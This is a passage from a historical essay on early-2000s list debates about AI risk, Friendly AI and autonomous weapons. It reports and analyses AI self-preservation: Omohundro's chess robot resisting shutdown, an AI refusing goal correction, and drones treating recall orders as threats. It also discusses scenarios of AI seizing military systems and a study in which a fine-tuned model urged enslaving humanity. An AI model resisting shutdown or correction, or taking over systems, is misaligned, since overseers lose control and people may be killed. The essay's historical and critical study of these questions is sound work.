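That spring, list members were also arguing about Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of Wired, Joy (2000) wrote that a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had alarmed him. He came to think that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. Joy had once worked for DARPA, putting a version of Unix on the internet. He had known that fields like weapons research raised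 moral dilemmas, but he had not expected to face them in his own.

Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on two possible futures. In one, people come to depend on machines so completely that they cannot turn them off. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else, which is what Drexler feared about states.

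Joy wrote that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, largely for military use, while companies were doing almost all the work on the new technologies, which had obvious commercial uses. Profit, habit and competition drove the companies, even without a war or an implacable enemy. Joy thought an arms race over these technologies might be the greatest risk of all, because such a race is very hard to stop once it begins.

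The commercial origin also makes a ban harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium plants and detect the radioactivity from a test. But an inspector in a robotics company has to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary product development, while the company tries to protect its trade secrets. Joy accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom under inspection on the scale he wanted.

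For AI, the claim about companies has held up better than almost anything else in these debates. Companies built the leading general systems of the 2020s, and armed forces became their customers. The claim was less accurate for AI in 2000, because DARPA had funded much of the research for decades. Commercial origin also does not prevent military use, as Joy recognised when he wrote that these technologies do not divide clearly into civilian and military ones.

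Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His best example was the United States, which gave up biological weapons unilaterally because such weapons, once developed, would be easy for others to copy. The example is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it.

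### The futurists' replies to Joy

Much of the list was hostile to Joy's essay. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, thought it sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Hanson called the essay a sermon and compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disapproves of how his descendants will live. Finney made the more substantial criticism that Joy had counted the dangers of technology but ignored those of his own plan, such as universal monitoring and the deaths of poor people if growth stopped. He also cited the Y2K bug, which had caused far less trouble that January than many people, including himself, had feared. He concluded that the odds of a catastrophe matter as well as the stakes.

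Other members agreed with Joy about the danger, though not about the remedy. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, called the essay thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian", and predicted that most of humanity would agree with Joy about wanting to survive. Zero Powers did not share Drexler's confidence in shields and did not want to risk the species on 50-50 odds. Robert Bradbury put the chance of avoiding extinction at 80 to 90 per cent and thought open research would allow the kind of safety conferences that wartime secrecy had prevented. Still, Bradbury most feared self-evolving AI with no moral code.

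More gave the fullest reply that May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and followed it with a press release. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both enormous benefits and "defensive and offensive military capabilities". He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the new technologies, they would disarm themselves, so he concluded that open societies should develop them faster and use them for defence.

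This is Vinge's argument against bans, and it is strong against sweeping relinquishment. But More's alternative, in which an open society accelerates its work on defensive nanotechnology, is itself a race. A rival cannot easily tell that work from preparation for an attack. Gubrud had raised this problem, and More did not explain how to solve it. More did grant that futurists had to keep working on the danger of unfriendly AI.

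Wired's readers were kinder to Joy. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a June post expressing disappointment, reports that the July issue carried replies from 85 of them, most favourable. Kurzweil wanted to give up only narrowly defined technologies. Vinge warned against any ban that could be enforced only with the banned technology. That would be a serious problem for a ban on AI if catching a secret AI project requires a better AI. By February 2001, Yudkowsky considered the threats Joy described "more or less real" and thought only his remedies were unworkable.

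### Taking people out of the control loop

That August, in a thread about opponents of technology, D. den Otter joked about SkyNet, the automated defence system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, took the idea seriously. On 30 August Leitl wrote that the human "has to be removed from the control loop" in advanced weapons, if only because of latency, the time a person takes to react. Leitl argued that machines able to respond quickly to complicated situations would therefore dominate the battlefield. Time and a new rivalry, perhaps between Europe, North America and Asia, would in Leitl's view be enough to restart the arms race.

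Leitl's argument is strongest when there is little time to react. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship, at 700 metres a second, arrives in less than 30 seconds, and by 2000 navies had long had guns that could fire at such missiles without waiting for a person. The argument is weaker for a drone circling over a valley of farmers. The farmers are unlikely to shoot it down, so its operator can take several minutes to look at them. Jamming might cut the operator off, but a faster drone would not solve that communication problem. If the enemy also has fast drones, however, slow approval may again lose the battle. Others on these lists still expected people to keep control of the final decision. James Rogers wrote on SL4 the following March that "humans will still pull the trigger."

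Leitl also thought that an AI that felt threatened could take over existing military and civil systems because computer security was so poor. He found the films unrealistic only in how long the war lasted and in having human survivors. This scenario depends more on insecure weapons than on autonomous ones, since an intruder can also hijack a remotely piloted drone. But a crew that has to load and fire a weapon by hand may notice that an order is strange and refuse it, and armies lose that check when they remove people for the sake of speed. Leitl's concern about security still applies, but like Gubrud, he had no theory of what goals an AI would have, and assumed only that it would defend itself.

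J. R. Molloy argued, in a message that Greg Burch quoted on 10 September, that governments could plainly see that leadership in AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology would give them the balance of power. When Molloy added that the US military was spending millions on AI, Franklin Wayne Poley replied on 25 September that this "could be a nightmare". He imagined machines that learned better than people and worked on military science 24 hours a day.

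Samantha Atkins thought such machines were at least two decades away, given the hardware and software of the time. But she was uneasy about her estimate, because the list's average forecast for basic assemblers had fallen from more than twenty years to about twelve since March. Her minimum for AI was sound, but the forecast for assemblers was far too optimistic, which is a good reason not to treat a list's consensus as evidence.

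The evidence about secret military research was also weak. On 6 October Molloy pointed out that DARPA was funding Golem, a robotics project at Brandeis University, and suggested that much more such work was hidden. Another member doubted that the best researchers were working on military AI. The public grant shows that DARPA was interested in robotics, but not how much other research it was keeping secret.

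Rogers and Molloy came closest to explaining how a race could lead to a loss of control. Rogers expected governments to expand their AIs as fast as they could while still, in theory, controlling them, but he thought the AIs would improve fairly slowly. On 3 October Molloy replied that an arms race would create a motive to go faster, so superintelligence might emerge overnight.

The previous day, in a message that Dan Fabulich quoted, Rogers had argued that developers could keep an AI safe by limiting its computing resources. Such limits are physically possible, and a restricted AI could still be extremely useful. But the governments in Rogers's forecast would be under pressure to loosen the limits whenever a rival seemed to be catching up. Regulation might have relieved that pressure, but Rogers opposed it on principle and thought it would be futile.

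### Whether to bomb an AI laboratory

Leitl said he would "literally nuke individual facilities" to stop a dangerous AI if the threat were convincing. On 29 September, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was sure he knew better than the people who had built the AI. Yudkowsky expected one group to create one mind, which would then create the Singularity. He therefore saw the matter as a single engineering decision, and thought politics and coercion could only lower the chance of a good outcome. In a second message, he admitted that he was not enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever came first. He said all he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

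Leitl thought the risks justified using force against researchers, because if he was wrong some of them would die, but if they were wrong everyone would. On 1 October Yudkowsky objected that this rule would let anybody kill anybody whose work they feared. It would give Yudkowsky the right to kill Leitl, whose preference for nanotechnology might slow down AI. Leitl replied that errors were unavoidable, that he would want several expert opinions first, and that runaway AI was even worse than out-of-control nanomachines. He also wanted people to settle in space, but he did not think distance would protect them from a superintelligence.

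The next day Finney listed four things Leitl had to assume: the project would produce an AI, the AI would keep improving without hitting a bottleneck, it would want to wipe out humanity, and it would be able to. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. With six billion people alive, that is still an expected 375 million deaths, so Finney's list alone does not refute Leitl's argument. The better objections are that an attacker cannot reliably identify the right laboratory and that other governments may answer a nuclear strike with one of their own.

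Finney's last assumption also bears on weapons. He noted that intelligence is not omnipotence and that an AI would have physical handicaps. Molloy agreed, remarking that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his electric wheelchair could make him. The army Leitl had described in August would remove this limit, because an AI without a body could use the army's thousands of armed, connected machines.

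Finney also suggested that replacing humanity with something more intelligent and more conscious might not be entirely evil. Samantha Atkins called the destruction of humanity "as bad as it gets" and asked by what standard of good it could be anything else. People who disagree about this will also disagree about how much risk justifies force, even if they estimate the risk to be the same.

Yudkowsky's claim that there would be one group and one mind has not held up, since several companies in more than one country now build comparable systems. His view of force changed too. By 2023 he was calling for an international agreement to limit AI training and saying that governments should be willing to enforce it by air strike. This still differs from Leitl's proposal, because states would agree on the rules beforehand, but it gives politics and coercion the role he had denied them in 2000.

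One member wrote that they had no big concerns about an AI turning evil from its own motives, but feared "evil humans using AI in evil ways". Molloy praised the remark as realistic and attributed it to Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, who replied that he had not written it.

Leitl's own interests showed how hard it would be to choose targets. On 2 October he mentioned that he was more interested in molecular circuitry, and Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't just said those labs should be nuked. Two days later Leitl compared the technology to genetic engineering, which can produce a treatment for leukaemia or a biological weapon. Molecular circuits would be needed to copy human minds into computers, which he wanted, but would also be very useful to anyone building the superhuman AI he was prepared to bomb.

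## Friendly AI moves the danger from the weapon to the goal system, 2001 to 2008

In June 2001, less than a year after the argument about bombing laboratories, Yudkowsky set out his theory in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. He told designers to assume from the start that their AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours and would have its own molecular nanotechnology. This was a worse case than the one Leitl had imagined, in which a hostile AI took over an army's weapons.

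He defended this as ordinary engineering caution. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes that few cars will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. An AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it runs a city's traffic, but the reverse does not follow. The assumption also makes existing weapons nearly irrelevant, because keeping an AI away from missiles protects almost no one if it can build any weapon. Safety then depends on the AI's goals.

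### Why an AI need not have human vices

In this theory, an AI's goal system consists of supergoals, which it values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. A subgoal's value is the value of what it leads to, multiplied by the probability that it will lead there. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 14.81 × 0.83, or 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to the action, the event immediately loses that value.

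A traffic controller whose only supergoal is to keep cars moving might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would do so without fanaticism, because it would never have considered that this is bad. A friendly controller would reduce congestion because people want to get places, so it could work out that running them over defeats the purpose. A drone that kills farmers to keep a road clear has the same problem as the first controller.

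Much of the work argues against a different worry, that an AI will rebel out of resentment or ambition. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. A person who is punched clenches their fists without thinking, but the AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To hit back, it would have to work out that the punch was deliberate, that the attacker wanted to harm it in particular, and that people are less likely to hit those who hit back. Evolution built this response into humans over millions of years. Yudkowsky thought such complicated machinery was as unlikely to appear in source code by itself as a pizza was to grow on a palm tree. He thought the same of selfishness, which he believed evolution had added to human minds and a designer would not need to remove from an AI.

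People kept replying that retaliation is useful, so a clever AI would adopt it. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might retaliate when that served its supergoals, but saw no reason for it to acquire an instinct to do so. The instinct would save perhaps 1 per cent of the time needed to respond, but would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged everything it cared about.

This is a good argument against the kind of AI seen in films, which hates its masters. It does not show that an AI will be peaceful, since a mind with no love of power may still find power useful. It also assumes that programmers design an AI's mind. The language models of the 2020s learn from human writing, including its grudges and threats, so they can pick up human vices from the data.

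### How programmers would correct the AI's morals

Yudkowsky expected programmers to make moral mistakes, so the AI had to let them correct its goals. But an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to refuse. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self would then pursue only the other two, which is worse by its current goals.

His solution was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what friendliness really is, and the programmers' statements as evidence. In his worked example, the AI starts 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly. If a programmer says that it is, the AI becomes 99.86 per cent sure. If the programmer says that it is unfriendly, the AI becomes 99.90 per cent sure that it is unfriendly. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is friendly still rises to about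 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

The method works only if the programmers are honest. In the example, they call an unfriendly action friendly 1 per cent of the time. If they did so half the time, their approval would raise the AI's confidence only from 90 to 93.5 per cent. More assurances would not help much, because they would come from the same unreliable people. Yudkowsky saw this problem and wanted the AI eventually to learn how its programmers reasoned, so that it could tell a sound judgement from a mistake. His ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong.

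Yudkowsky therefore opposed unbreakable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought would set the programmers against the AI. If an AI no longer wanted to be friendly, he wrote, "you've already lost." His theory was uncomfortable for anyone planning to build a weapon that would follow an army's orders, because he wanted an AI to outgrow such orders.

### A machine gun that tells friend from foe

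In March 2001 Jimmy Wales, who had helped launch Wikipedia two months earlier, wrote on SL4 that smarter computers would have military uses long before anyone had a full AI. He imagined a heavy machine gun with an automatic mode like the one on a camera. The soldier would pull the trigger and sweep the barrel, and the gun would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends. It would need excellent vision, but Wales had in mind computers between a thousand and a million times as powerful as existing ones for the same price.

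Rogers answered on 6 March that weapons were limited by the strength, weight and heat resistance of materials, not by computing. The most advanced systems then in testing ran on old, slow chips, which could already give directions faster than a machine could move. The gun would have to recognise a target and redirect its barrel within a few hundredths of a second, while muzzle blast blinded its sensors and recoil shook its optics. He added that soldiers also fire at many things other than people, and that no single soldier could carry a gun of that size.

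Rogers also questioned whether a camera could identify enemies. He argued that people often cannot tell friends from enemies at arm's length, let alone at a thousand metres, and that an enemy may wear their own side's uniform. He asked what the gun would do about a man in civilian clothes who hid his weapon when he saw the gun pointing at him, and whether the man would count as a civilian if the machine had never detected the weapon.

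Rogers was probably wrong about computing. His slow chips were adequate for steering and aiming, but recognising people and objects in ordinary scenes needed vastly more computation, and progress came when researchers had it. His point about the hidden gun has held up much better, because a sharper picture does not show what a man intends. Lawyers and roboticists took up the same problem a few years later, in the academic debate about telling combatants from civilians. Wales's idea has partly come true. Armies can now buy rifle sights that delay a shot until the aim is right, although the soldier still chooses the target.

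### Whether combat would corrupt a Friendly AI

The military question became more practical in May 2002, when Stephen Reed of Cycorp, in Austin, Texas, joined SL4. Cycorp was building Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts written in formal logic, partly with DARPA's money. Reed described a DARPA project to help software find relationships in counter-terrorism data. The company's first product looked for ways an adversary could break into a network, and a strategic military facility was already using it. He also sketched a route from Cyc to a seed AI, in which Cycorp would extend Cyc's vocabulary until Cyc could represent its own behaviour, let Cyc's knowledge govern that behaviour, and then build on the result.

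Cyc was a long way from this. It had over a million facts, but only about ten for each term, which Reed admitted was far too few, and it could not pursue goals or start tasks by itself. Without goals, it had no morals to corrupt, so any danger lay in its successors. The Pentagon wanted some kind of successor, and that November Computerworld's *Good Morning, Dave* (2002) reported that DARPA was inviting proposals for a "cognitive system" that would reason, learn from experience and explain itself. Kurzweil commented that it helps if autonomous weapons are intelligent.

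Reed believed that a Friendly AI could do military work, and Yudkowsky (2002) reluctantly agreed in *Military Friendly AI* on 27 June. He did not intend to build military AI and would have been more comfortable calling it too dangerous to try, but he found nothing in his theory to support that claim.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that some researchers can work on weapons in good conscience, just as some decent people become soldiers. In his view, if such a researcher honestly believes that a war is right, a young AI can advise a commander, or even control a weapon, without moral damage. Killing for apparently good reasons might corrupt a person, but he saw no way for it to give a Friendly AI a taste for attacking people.

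This step depends on the 2001 theory, in which the AI keeps its beliefs about what is good separate from its record of what it has done. An AI that gets its character from training may have no such separation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. This looks rather like the corruption Yudkowsky had ruled out. But when the training examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. So he may have been right that an honest reason matters, but he was wrong to think that the deeds could do no harm.

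Yudkowsky did not require the researcher to be right about the war. In his view, an AI that had fought in an unjust war should, once it grew up, "say 'Oops' and get over it." If the drone over the valley were a young Friendly AI, and had killed the family because its honest programmer was mistaken about the war, its moral development would be intact, though the family would still be dead. Yudkowsky asked what war would do to the AI because he expected the grown AI to matter much more than any war. In this argument, he hardly addressed what the AI would do to people in the meantime.

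Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which a researcher tells the AI that the war is unjust but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because the AI will later save more lives than it takes. He thought an AI could accept this without ill effects, since nobody had lied to it. But the researcher also tells the AI that it is too young to second-guess human ethics, and Yudkowsky would have been alarmed if a general had said the same thing. The two orders differ only in whether the speaker intends to let the AI grow up, which the AI cannot easily check.

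The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Creating Friendly AI*. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted a precautionary rule against attacking people even when an attack looks like a good idea. He had imagined a Friendly AI that worked enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology but refused to develop weapons. Such an AI would be no use for controlling a gun. The 2002 post contains no explanation of what happened to the rule.

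### Commanders who want a tool

Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the people in charge of the AI. In his theory, they could permanently damage a Friendly AI either by telling it something they did not believe or by giving bad feedback to the parts of it that corrected moral mistakes. To illustrate the second, he wrote that if the Singularity Institute sold an advertising AI that refused to place cigarette advertisements, the institute would refund the customer and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI had found an error in its makers' morals. He suspected that if an army's AI refused to fight a particular war, the army would first argue with it using rationalisations and then alter it "to bring it back into line." Either response could cripple the abilities meant to make the AI safe.

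Yudkowsky also described two copies of one Friendly AI serving on opposite sides of a war. They have the same goals and reason in the same way, so if they can talk and share what they know, they should reach the same view of the war, and at least one would then stop fighting. This problem doesn't arise with two copies of a missile, and it is why an army would not want a Friendly AI. To keep both copies fighting, each side would have to give its copy a different goal, such as serving its owner, which is the obedience Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. He could accept an AI soldier that followed its conscience and would die before it fought for the wrong side, but not an AI that was merely a weapon.

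He pointed out that a company might also suppress an AI's scruples, as might any organisation whose leaders cared about something else more than the Singularity. The military setting therefore mattered less than whether developers could be honest with their AI and let it grow up, so somebody who wanted to make AI safe had no special reason to study war.

But Yudkowsky's own examples suggest that armies are a special case. A company can refund one customer and sell to another, but an army depends on obedience at every level, and a refusal in battle may get its soldiers killed. It therefore has a much stronger reason to want a docile machine. Yudkowsky partly recognised this. He wondered whether anyone could explain the difference between a mind and a tool to a general, or put it in a DARPA grant. If someone who knew the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a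 seed AI with money meant for weapons. Answering his question would require studying armies, procurement and military law, and the theory of goal systems would be little help. A version of the question came back in the 2026 disputes over military use of commercial models.

By May 2003, Yudkowsky was calling the 2001 theory "confessedly incomplete". In 2004 he replaced its account of what a Friendly AI should aim for with a proposal that became known as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He later told readers to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Without the theory, his claim that combat would do an AI no harm has little support. The warning about commanders still stands, because it rests mostly on how armies behave.

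### Whether politics could make AI safe

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and Joy's relinquishment. He trusted the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. He expected Congress to demand something like Asimov's laws, and thought no inspector could verify the things that mattered, such as whether programmers had been honest with their AI. He also thought a ban would give the lead to fringe groups and rogue states. According to a June 2002 post to the Extropians list, attempts to slow AI down would hurt non-profit and university researchers more than companies, and companies more than the military.

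Yudkowsky was not very worried that racing would make developers careless, because he estimated that friendliness would take less than a tenth of the programming effort, so a rival who skipped it would gain little. He made an exception for the case where computers became so powerful that people could evolve an AI instead of designing one. Friendliness would then take most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. Humanity might survive ten leading projects in that case, but not a hundred. Developers now produce the leading systems by training them with huge amounts of computing power, and they understand the results poorly. That is closer to the exception than to what Yudkowsky expected, so Gubrud's worry about competition applies to safety work as well as to weapons.

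Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made the fullest objection. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars rather than five thousand, and that the owners would choose the AIs' values, largely regardless of what researchers wanted. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. If researchers objected, a government might seize their work and forbid them to publish, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Because the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, the owners could define them as they pleased. He thought only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

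Yudkowsky replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over." He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and the problem is that somebody may do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values can as easily give it values that are fair to the whole species, while anyone who doesn't will get an AI that does something they never intended, and will die with everybody else. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood how to do this would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power.

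The reply assumes that deep understanding makes people generous, and there is little evidence for that. The physicists of the Manhattan Project understood their subject very well, but a government decided what to do with their bomb. The reply also leaves out partial success, in which an AI obeys its owner well enough to be profitable or to win battles, without being good for anyone else. Companies have since built models that follow instructions fairly well, and they did it without the deep theory of morality that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

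Yudkowsky conceded that some programs might have major social effects and powerful owners but be unable to improve themselves rapidly, a category that would include the software in every armed drone then in existence. He wrote that these programs "are *not* the kind of AI I worry about", and he was willing to leave disputes about them to ordinary politics.

Hibbard answered that an AI that valued military victory might kill a lot of people. He pointed to nuclear power, where Americans expected government employees to check designs that most voters could not understand. He thought the people who taught young AIs should go through the same kind of screening as those who control major weapons.

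Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about speed. Regulators would have time to act if progress was gradual, but not if an AI could become superintelligent almost overnight. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He answered the worry about secret projects by arguing that they would need large computers and many skilled people, both of which are hard to hide. He imagined a federal safe AI project on the scale of the defence budget, then about $400 billion a year.

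That proposal does not fit well with his critique, because the government that would run the safe AI project is the one he expected to give its AI military values. He relied on voters to prevent this, but voters who feel threatened often want a stronger army. He called unregulated work in other countries "a disturbing problem" and hoped that undemocratic governments would keep disappearing, but they have not.

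Yudkowsky's best point was against Hibbard's own design, which would reward an AI for human happiness as shown by people's faces, voices and body language. He objected that quintillions of microscopic mannequins would meet that goal equally well. The AI would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. If so, even a conscientious regulator would have caused a disaster by requiring Hibbard's design. Hibbard explained better who would own powerful AI, but Yudkowsky explained better how it could go wrong even when its owners meant well, and a government building an AI for its army needs to worry about both problems.

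### States and weapons in the papers of 2002 to 2008

By this time, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom sorted disasters by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and he classed genocide as terminal but local. A robot army that exterminated one nation would be in the same class, and would be an existential risk only if it led to a larger disaster.

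States and weapons are still prominent in the paper. Bostrom listed eleven ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, beginning with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and then nuclear war. Under nanotechnology he repeated Gubrud's argument about arms races and first strikes. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, and the danger there is a mistake by its makers. Bostrom's example is an AI that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. *Creating Friendly AI* has a similar case involving the Riemann hypothesis. Under a separate heading, Bostrom considered a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world.

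In Gubrud's paper, general AI and assemblers drove a single arms race. Bostrom listed the arms race under nanotechnology and the programming mistake under AI. Listing risks separately makes them easy to compare, but it can hide how one causes another. Two governments racing to build superintelligence would have less time to check its goals, so their rivalry could lead to the programming mistake, the fourth disaster on the list. Bostrom did take states seriously as a possible remedy. He wanted international cooperation, but he also thought a powerful country might have to violate another's sovereignty pre-emptively to stop an existential threat.

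Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006, appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In the paper's best-known story, which Yudkowsky warned might not be true, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. The network does perfectly on photographs the researchers had set aside for testing, but no better than chance in the Army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

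Yudkowsky used the story to show how an AI can learn something other than what its makers meant to teach. His other example was Hibbard's plan to train an AI on smiling faces, which might lead it to fill space with tiny pictures of smiles. When Hibbard read the draft, he objected that both examples were failures of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would surely know a human being from a smiley face. He had also given up the idea of fixing an AI's recognition of human emotions in advance, and wanted the AI to keep learning.

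Hibbard's complaint is fair when applied to the tank detector, which a better network and better photographs would improve, but it does not fully answer Yudkowsky. If every tank in the training set stands under a cloudy sky, "find tanks" and "find clouds" fit the photographs equally well. A more intelligent AI might understand which goal its trainers meant, but nothing in that training would make it pursue that goal over the other. In either case the weapon would attack when it is cloudy, and a general deciding whether to trust the detector would care more about that than about whether the AI had misunderstood its trainers or learned a different goal.

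In the chapter, Yudkowsky classifies strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Speeding up a good technology takes only one determined group. Slowing down a dangerous one takes most of the world, and stopping it takes everyone, which he thought impossible. By this reasoning, a small institute should work on Friendly AI rather than on treaties. The classification is less useful for weapons, because a treaty can do some good even if some countries don't sign it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the use and trade of mines still fell sharply for many years.

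Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the most general version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs, even with very different goals, would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being switched off and acquire resources, unless their designers took special care. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would not be selfish unless someone built selfishness into it. Omohundro showed how an AI could act selfishly without any such instinct, because it had a goal and could plan.

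States and armies have almost no part in this theory, which holds that a chess robot would be dangerous even in a peaceful world. The theory also does not apply to most weapons. A guided missile cannot reason about its own future, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. But if the drone guarding the road could plan weeks ahead, it would predict that its recall would leave the road open to attack, and it might treat the recall order as another threat to the road.

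Omohundro thought careful designers would prevent such behaviour, but a military buyer might ask for much of it. A useful combat drone avoids capture, carries on when the enemy jams its radio, and ignores a command to land if the command might be fake. If the drone ignored such a command in a test, an engineer would have to find out whether it did so because it had classed the command as possibly fake or because it had a goal of staying in the air.

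## Armed robots and the start of a campaign against them, 2003 to 2009

While Yudkowsky and Omohundro were writing about machines that might resist being switched off, the American armed forces were buying thousands of robots that could do very little without an operator. P. W. Singer, a defence analyst, collected the numbers for his book *Wired for War*. According to his *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), the force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground. There were about 150 in Iraq by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. The invasion force had a handful of unmanned aircraft. By May 2009, the American forces had more than 7,000, according to Singer's *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009).

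These totals are rough. Singer sometimes gave 12,000 as the number of ground robots in Iraq and sometimes as the whole American inventory. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2009) counted only 4,000 to 6,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan together, so 12,000 is more plausible as the total inventory.

Most of the machines were unarmed. The PackBot, a 42-pound robot about the size of a lawn mower, helped soldiers take apart roadside bombs, which caused 40 per cent of American deaths in Iraq. The most popular aircraft, the four-pound Raven, was thrown like a javelin, and soldiers used its cameras to look over the next hill. Sharkey knew of only three ground robots built to carry guns, and a soldier aimed and fired each of them by remote control. Some troops had also strapped mines to cheap scouting robots and driven them into alleys where they suspected an ambush.

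Robots killed mostly from the air. The Predator fleet grew from fewer than ten aircraft in 2001 to about 180 in 2007, and operators thousands of miles away decided when to fire the missiles. In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, Sharkey (2008) wrote that all these systems still had a human in the loop for lethal force, though he expected that to change. So almost none of the machines in Singer's totals were autonomous weapons.

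Defensive guns and missiles came closer to autonomy. One system shot down incoming rockets so quickly that its operator had half a second to overrule it, and Singer reported that few operators were willing to try. Half a second is too short to check much, so a human veto may have little practical effect. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft after wrongly classifying them as missiles.

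There were also practical reasons to expect more autonomy. Remote control takes a lot of staff, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme planned brigades with 330 unmanned vehicles and 300 manned ones. In 2000 Congress had set a target of making a third of ground combat vehicles driverless by 2015. The army missed the target, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, but critics at the time reasonably took both plans as evidence that armies wanted more autonomy.

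### Sparrow on who is to blame

RISKS, the email digest that had carried the missile defence debate in the 1980s, still published posts about military software. In *Battlefield Robotics are risk to the world* (Nilges, 2004), a programmer recalled adding error checks to older colleagues' code and argued that no clear line separates one programmer's responsibility from another's. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, used the question of responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons.

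In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned and has reasons for what it does. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an AI does it.

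He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He concluded that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

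Sparrow argued that the programmers may not be to blame when the machine attacks the wrong target. They may have warned the army of this risk, and if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine into battle, as a gunner does who fires a shell that may land off target. Sparrow thought it was therefore right to hold officers responsible for what the weapons of 2007 did. But if a machine truly chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing someone for another agent's decision.

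The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Someone could switch it off or damage it, but Sparrow argued that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. Such a machine would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and the army would have no reason to send it in a soldier's place. He expected advanced weapons to be more like child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them.

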